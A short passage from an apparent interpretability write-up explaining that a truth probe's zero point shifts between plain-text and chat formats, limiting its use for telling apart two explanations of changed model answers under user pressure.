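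Format alone can move a probe's scores. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* applied a truth probe trained on plain text to the same kind of statements in a chat format. The probe still ranked true statements above false ones, with an ROC area of .92 in Llama 3.3 70B and .99 in Qwen3 8B, but its zero point had moved. A probe can therefore show whether pressure has made true and false claims harder to separate. The model's answers look the same whether the user made every claim seem more plausible or lowered the model's threshold. A probe is much less reliable for telling these two cases apart, because its own scale may have shifted too.
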